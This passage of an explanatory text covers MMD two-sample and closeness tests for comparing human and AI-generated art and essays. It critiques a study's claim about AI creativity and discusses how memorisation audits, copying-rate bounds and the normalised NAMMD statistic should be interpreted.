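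| Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, art by style | CLIP, cut to 64 numbers by UMAP | Gaussian, median | 250 per group | 30 split-half controls, none rejected |
| Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, five generators | CLIP, probably without UMAP | Gaussian, median | Up to 500 per group | Bootstrap intervals for the distances only |
| Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, Monet | CLIP | Gaussian, median | 200 per group | 3 split-half controls, none rejected |
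| Nieth and colleagues, five registers | 67 grammatical counts | Gaussian, median of human texts | 600 per group | Range of distances between human samples |
| Song and colleagues, relative test | Internal states of a GPT-2 detector | Deep kernel trained on HC3 | 512 tokens against the rest of HC3 | False accusations among 50 human passages per experiment |
| Zakharov and colleagues, abstracts | Multilingual sentence encoder | Gaussian, median, for the MMD test | Several sizes | False-positive rate at each size |

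## What follows when the test rejects, or fails to reject?

A rejection is evidence that the human and generated embeddings come from different distributions. It doesn't show what causes the difference or whether it is large enough to matter. Mukherjee and Chang draw a conclusion about creativity from their art results, but that conclusion depends on premises the test can't check.

### The argument against the "stochastic parrot"

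The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model only repeated its training data, its output would have the same distribution as that data.
2. The human paintings in AI-ArtBench represent the training data.
3. The test rejects the hypothesis that the human and generated pictures have the same distribution.
4. Therefore the model does more than repeat its training data.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The rejection is well supported, since it occurred in all ten styles and for both generators. The doubtful premises are those about what a copying model would produce and what the human paintings represent.

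Mukherjee and Chang accept that a rejection isn't enough, because a generator of random noise would also differ from human art. They therefore add that people could tell the AI pictures from human ones only 58% of the time. They use the term "interpolative distinctiveness" for output that looks human but doesn't match the human distribution, and take such output as a sign that the models recombine learned patterns.

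A failure to reject would not have shown that the models copy. A perfectly trained model that copied nothing would also match its training distribution, and Mukherjee and Chang mention that matching it is the theoretical goal of training. Two random halves of the human paintings also match, but this doesn't show that one half copied the other.

### Copying that still leads to a rejection

A model that copies its training data matches the distribution of that data only if it copies every item accurately and equally often. Suppose a model only reprints five human paintings, chosen at random. If the average similarity between two random paintings is 0.6, the expected squared MMD is (1 − 0.6)/5, or 0.08, which is very close to the published value of 0.078 for Latent Diffusion with all styles pooled. People would also take the output for human art, since humans painted the originals. The model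 would therefore meet both of Mukherjee and Chang's conditions even though all of its output is copied.

Real models that memorise do copy unevenly. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained a small image generator on only 200 photographs. Of the 500 pictures it produced, 401 were near-copies, and these came from 128 of the photographs. If the model had been equally likely to copy each photograph, they would have come from about 173.

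The test rejected for very noisy copies of human paintings, so a model that reproduced its training images with that much noise would also count as distinctive.

Stable Diffusion is unlikely to work by reprinting five paintings, because anyone who looked through a few dozen of its pictures would notice. Looking at the pictures rules out this kind of copying, and the MMD test adds no further evidence against it.

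### The stand-in for the training data

AI-ArtBench's human paintings are a curated set with the same number of works in each style. Image generators are trained mostly on pictures from the web, where one captioned "Impressionist" might be a poster, a framed print or a photograph of a museum wall. A model that reproduced those pictures perfectly would still differ from the curated paintings, and the test would reject. The rejection would show only that the paintings are a poor substitute for the training data.

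This is partly avoidable, because some of Stable Diffusion's training data can still be obtained. Majhi and Bagchi retrieved 2,480 of its training images through public links. An analyst could run the MMD test on AI-ArtBench's human paintings and training images with similar captions. If they were as far apart as the human and generated pictures, the argument would be much weaker. Mukherjee and Chang recommend comparisons with other training data as future work.

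### Subject, prompts and image files

Many of the differences an embedding captures have nothing to do with creativity. Mukherjee and Chang rule out one of them, a different mix of styles, by comparing pictures within each style. But two sets of Baroque pictures can still differ in subject, for example if one contains more portraits.

The AI-ArtBench prompts were based on the human works, so the subjects should be roughly similar. The Monet comparison controls more by fixing the artist and the subject. Neither design removes differences in resolution or file format. If the human pictures are compressed photographs of canvases and the generated ones come straight from a model, the analyst should convert both to the same size and format before computing the embeddings.

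The result also depends on which outputs are tested. Mukherjee and Chang warn that parties to a lawsuit may pick prompts or pictures that favour their side, and they want courts to enforce sampling rules. A permutation test can't correct for this because it treats whatever the parties submit as a fair sample.

The school's essays show how matching can help. Suppose all essays are about either sport or politics. The average similarity is 0.7 between two essays on the same topic and 0.5 between two on different topics. Assume at first that the model writes exactly like the students on each topic. The students chose sport for 80% of their essays, and the model chose it for 30%.

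| Essays compared | Similarity among student essays | Similarity among model essays | Similarity between the groups | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics chosen freely | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.576 | 0.100 |
| Half on each topic in both groups | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Half on each topic, but the model has its own style | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.040 |

With 200 essays per group and a significance level of 0.01, the rejection threshold is about 0.006 if similar essays mainly have their topic in common. If the students and the model choose their topics freely, the test would reject essentially every time, even though a student and the model write about football in the same way.

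The school then sets 200 prompts, half on each topic, and collects one student essay and one model essay for each. The true squared MMD falls to zero, so the original rejection was due entirely to subject matter. If the school also swaps labels within each prompt, as described earlier, the test rejects no more than about 1% of the time.

In the last row, a student essay and a model essay are slightly less similar than two essays from one source, whatever the topics. This difference remains after matching, and the test still rejects. The school can rule out topic as the explanation, though length or formatting could still be responsible.

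Matching isn't always right. If the school wants to know what the model writes when the topic is left open, the model's tendency to write about politics is part of the answer, and matching would hide it.

### The memorisation audit

To rule out copying, Mukherjee and Chang supplemented the MMD test by taking 2,500 pictures from each of the two generators and finding each picture's closest match among 2,500 human works. They measured closeness with CLIP similarity, which reflects content; SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure; and LPIPS, which approximates how different two images look to people.

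To set a cut-off, they found each human work's closest match among the others in the same style. They flagged a generated picture if it was closer to a human work than 99% of the human works were to their closest matches.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion pictures flagged | Latent Diffusion pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0 | 0 |
| SSIM | 0 | 1 |
| LPIPS | 0 | 6 |

The two researchers inspected all seven flagged pictures and found that none shared a subject with its match. Five had warm colours similar to those in a single religious painting by Correggio.

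They also argue that the low counts are statistical evidence against systematic memorisation, because chance alone should flag 1% of the pictures, or about 25 per generator. This argument fails because the human cut-off doesn't give the false-positive rate for generated pictures. If 1% were the right rate, the chance of no flags among 2,500 independent pictures would be about one in 80 billion. Generated pictures evidently lie further from human works than human works lie from each other, as the MMD test had already indicated. A model could copy in 0.5% of its output and still stay below the supposed chance rate.

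The inspection is better evidence. Finding no copies in 2,500 pictures suggests, at 95% confidence, that the rate of copies the three measures can detect is below about 0.12%. A service that produced a million similar pictures could make up to 1,200 such copies. More importantly, the estimate covers only copies of the 2,500 works in the audit, which are a tiny fraction of the training data.

Other researchers have found copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by looking where they expected it. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) uses 70 training images that the model reproduces when given their captions, and 24 more that it reproduces in part. Majhi and Bagchi examined 61 images for which an existing benchmark supplies prompts that trigger copying. For each image, they measured the typical similarity between the original and the pictures generated from its prompts. They compared this with the same measurement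 for 300 ordinary captions, each paired with its own training image. They identified 36 of the 61 images as memorised at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means that at most 5% of the selected images should be mistakes on average.

The comparison with ordinary captions was essential. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each image with random images instead, they got 596 false discoveries among 2,365 controls. A picture generated from the caption "red bicycle" resembles the original image more than it resembles a random one, even if the model copied nothing.

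These results are consistent with the audit of the art. The prompts came from a benchmark designed to trigger copying, so the results provide little evidence of how often ordinary prompts trigger it. But they show that finding no copying in 2,500 paintings doesn't rule it out in the model's other output.

### How much copying can a rejection hide?

Mukherjee and Chang concede that rare copying can go unnoticed, and they express this as a mixture:

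Q = (1 − ε)Q<sub>novel</sub> + εP<sub>training</sub>

Here ε is the share of the output that the model copies from its training data. If the human sample represents that data and the kernel stays fixed, the copied share adds nothing to the distance, so

MMD²(P, Q) = (1 − ε)² MMD²(P, Q<sub>novel</sub>)

A copying rate of 1% lowers the squared MMD by only 2%, which nobody would notice.

But the formula also allows for frequent copying. Stable Diffusion's pooled squared MMD from human art was 0.125. If its novel pictures had a squared MMD of 0.5 from human art, half of its output could be copies, since 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125. If 90% of its output were copies, with the same novel pictures, the pooled squared MMD would be 0.005, ten times the largest value in the 2025 split-half controls for art. With 400 pictures per group, the test would probably still reject.

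Mukherjee and Chang therefore go too far when they write that a significant result rules out copying as a model's "dominant mode". The size of the distance sets only a loose limit on the copying rate. A squared MMD under a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 2, so a value of 0.125 implies a copying rate of at most 75%. This limit also assumes that the model copies evenly from data like the human sample.

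A test for copying needs a different comparison. Majhi and Bagchi use a model's output and two sets of real images, one from its training data and one it never saw. They count the generated images that nearly match a training image and subtract the number that nearly match an unseen one. Then they shuffle the "training" and "unseen" labels to get a p-value. A model that has only learned what photographs look like should be no more likely to match the training images than the unseen ones.

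They tried this on 28 small generators whose copying they could check directly. The test rejected for all four that copied heavily and for none of the 24 that copied little or nothing. In another experiment, they replaced ten of 500 generated pictures with near-copies, and the test rejected in all five runs. Under the mixture formula, the same 2% of copies would lower a squared MMD by about 4%.

The drawback is that the analyst needs the real training images and a comparable set that the model never saw. The guarantee is exact only if someone divided the images between the two sets at random. No such division exists for Stable Diffusion, so the test's results there depend on how well the analyst matches the two sets.

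### Why a small p-value doesn't mean a large difference

A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the difference between the distributions, because the test's threshold shrinks as the samples grow. If the true squared MMD is 0.001 and the threshold with 100 essays per group is 0.003, the test will usually fail to reject. With 1,000 essays per group, the threshold is about 0.0003, and the test will almost always reject, even though the difference is still trivial.

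In the comparison of three image encoders, Mukherjee and Chang report that most of the 90 tests gave a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. These p-values therefore can't show which differences were larger.

A rejection is more informative when it takes very few items. Mukherjee and Chang take the small samples needed in their 2025 art comparison as a sign that the difference is "fundamental". The difference must at least be large compared with the variation within each group. But a consistent difference in image resolution could be as easy to detect as one in artistic style.

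Failing to reject doesn't show that two distributions are equal. With raw pixels and six images per group, the test missed the difference between 4s and 9s in 92% of trials. A report of a nonsignificant result should therefore include the test's power to detect a difference that would matter.

### Reference distances and intervals

One way to interpret a squared MMD is to compare it with the distances between groups of human data, as Mukherjee and Chang do for art movements.

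| Comparison | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| Impressionism and Realism | 0.027 |
| Baroque and Surrealism | 0.744 |
| Human art and Latent Diffusion, average within styles | 0.775 |
| Human art and Stable Diffusion, average within styles | 0.837 |
| Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) | 0.859 |

They conclude that the gap between human and AI art is comparable to the largest gaps between human movements. Using human movements as a reference is a good idea, but if UMAP completely separated all the pairs above 0.7, as seems likely, the scale can't show which of them differ most. The analysis without UMAP, which gave about 0.23 for human art and Stable Diffusion, has no reference distances, so we can't tell whether 0.23 is closer to the gap between Impressionism and Realism or to the gap between Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e.

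A reference distance also doesn't identify the *kind* of difference. Mukherjee and Chang liken the gap to the "transformative" leaps between genres, but a difference in image quality could produce the same number. A more useful reference would be a human group attempting the same task. For the *Water Lilies*, that could be 200 paintings by people imitating Monet. If the squared MMD between their paintings and Monet's were 0.35, Stable Diffusion's 0.375 would look unremarkable.

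A confidence interval shows how precisely the samples determine the distance. The 2025 paper instead uses the term for the range of values that the statistic takes when the labels are shuffled. That range is centred near zero and shows what to expect if the two distributions are the same. The bootstrap intervals in the 2026 paper describe the distance itself. For Monet and Latent Diffusion, the interval is 0.171 to 0.200.

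Those intervals seem slightly too high. The estimate in that example is 0.181, but the middle of the interval is 0.1855. Drawing pictures with replacement puts some of them in a sample twice, and each duplicate counts as a perfect match within its group. With 200 pictures per group and an average similarity of 0.6, this adds about 0.004 to the squared MMD. The effect is minor here, but it could be larger than the distance itself when two sources are very similar.

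### Testing against a tolerance

Closeness testing builds the size of the difference into the hypothesis. The user chooses a tolerance, ε (unrelated to the copying rate above), and the null hypothesis becomes

distance(P, Q) ≤ ε

A rejection is then evidence that the distributions are further apart than the user is willing to accept. With a tolerance of zero, the test is the ordinary two-sample test.

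Shuffling the labels no longer gives a valid threshold. As Zhou and colleagues explain, the two distributions may differ even when this null hypothesis is true, so the items aren't exchangeable. The shuffled values centre on zero, when the threshold should reflect a true distance of ε. Their test instead relies on the fact that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples when the distributions differ. It rejects if the estimate exceeds

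ε + z × (standard error)

where z is 2.33 at a level of 0.01. Unlike a permutation test, this controls false positives only approximately.

Suppose the school measures how much essays from two ordinary school years differ and sets the tolerance at that value, 0.01. It then compares this year's student essays with the model's, and the standard error is 0.005. The threshold is 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.005, or about 0.022. An estimate of 0.04 would show that the model's essays differ from the students' by more than one school year's essays differ from another's.

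An estimate of 0.015 would not lead to a rejection, but it would not show that the model is within the tolerance either, because the true distance could easily be 0.02. Zhou and colleagues suggest reading such a result as "within tolerance", which is the same mistake as treating a failure to reject as proof of equality. To show that the model is within the tolerance, the school would have to reverse the hypotheses and reject only if the estimate plus 2.33 standard errors is below 0.01. With a standard error of 0.005, the estimate would have to be below about −0.002, so the school would need many more essays to reduce the standard error.

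Choosing the tolerance is the hard part. Zhou and colleagues recommend taking it from a reference pair whose difference is known to be acceptable. If there is no such pair, the user can add increasing amounts of noise to one data set and use the distance at the highest noise level that still seems negligible. The kernel has to be the same for the reference pair and the new pair.

### Why equal MMD values can hide unequal closeness

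Two pairs of distributions can have the same squared MMD even though one pair is much easier to tell apart. Suppose both have a squared MMD of 0.1. In the first pair, the average similarity is 0.2 within each group and 0.15 between the groups, and the items vary so much that the gap is small by comparison. In the second, the similarities are 0.9 and 0.85, and the items within each group vary so little that the same gap is easy to see.

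Zhou and colleagues designed a normalised statistic, NAMMD (norm-adaptive MMD), to account for this. They first released it in July 2025. For a Gaussian kernel, it is

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − A − B)

where A and B are the average similarities within the two distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, NAMMD is 0.1/3.6, or 0.028, for the varied groups and 0.1/2.2, or 0.045, for the bunched ones.

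The adjustment is fairly mild. The denominator always lies between 2 and 4, so NAMMD can change the order of two pairs only if their squared MMDs are within a factor of two. Dividing by only the within-group variation, 2 − A − B, would give 0.0625 and 0.5, which differ by a factor of 8 instead of 1.6.

The gains in power are also modest. Zhou and colleagues compared closeness tests based on NAMMD and on ordinary MMD, using the same kernel for both. The table shows the average power over five data sets.

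| Tolerance, in units of NAMMD | MMD | NAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 0.928 | 0.955 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.951 |
| 0.7 | 0.970 | 0.984 |

The proof that NAMMD is more powerful requires the new pair to have higher total within-group similarity than the reference pair, so it doesn't apply when the new pair is more varied.

Zhou and colleagues tried a test with a tolerance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a newer collection with the same 1,000 categories. They sorted the categories into ten groups by how much an image classifier's confidence changed between the two collections, and used one group, with an average change of 0.186, to set the tolerance. With 150 images per sample and a significance level of 0.05, the test rejected about 5% of the time for groups with the same or a smaller change, and more often for groups with a larger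 one.
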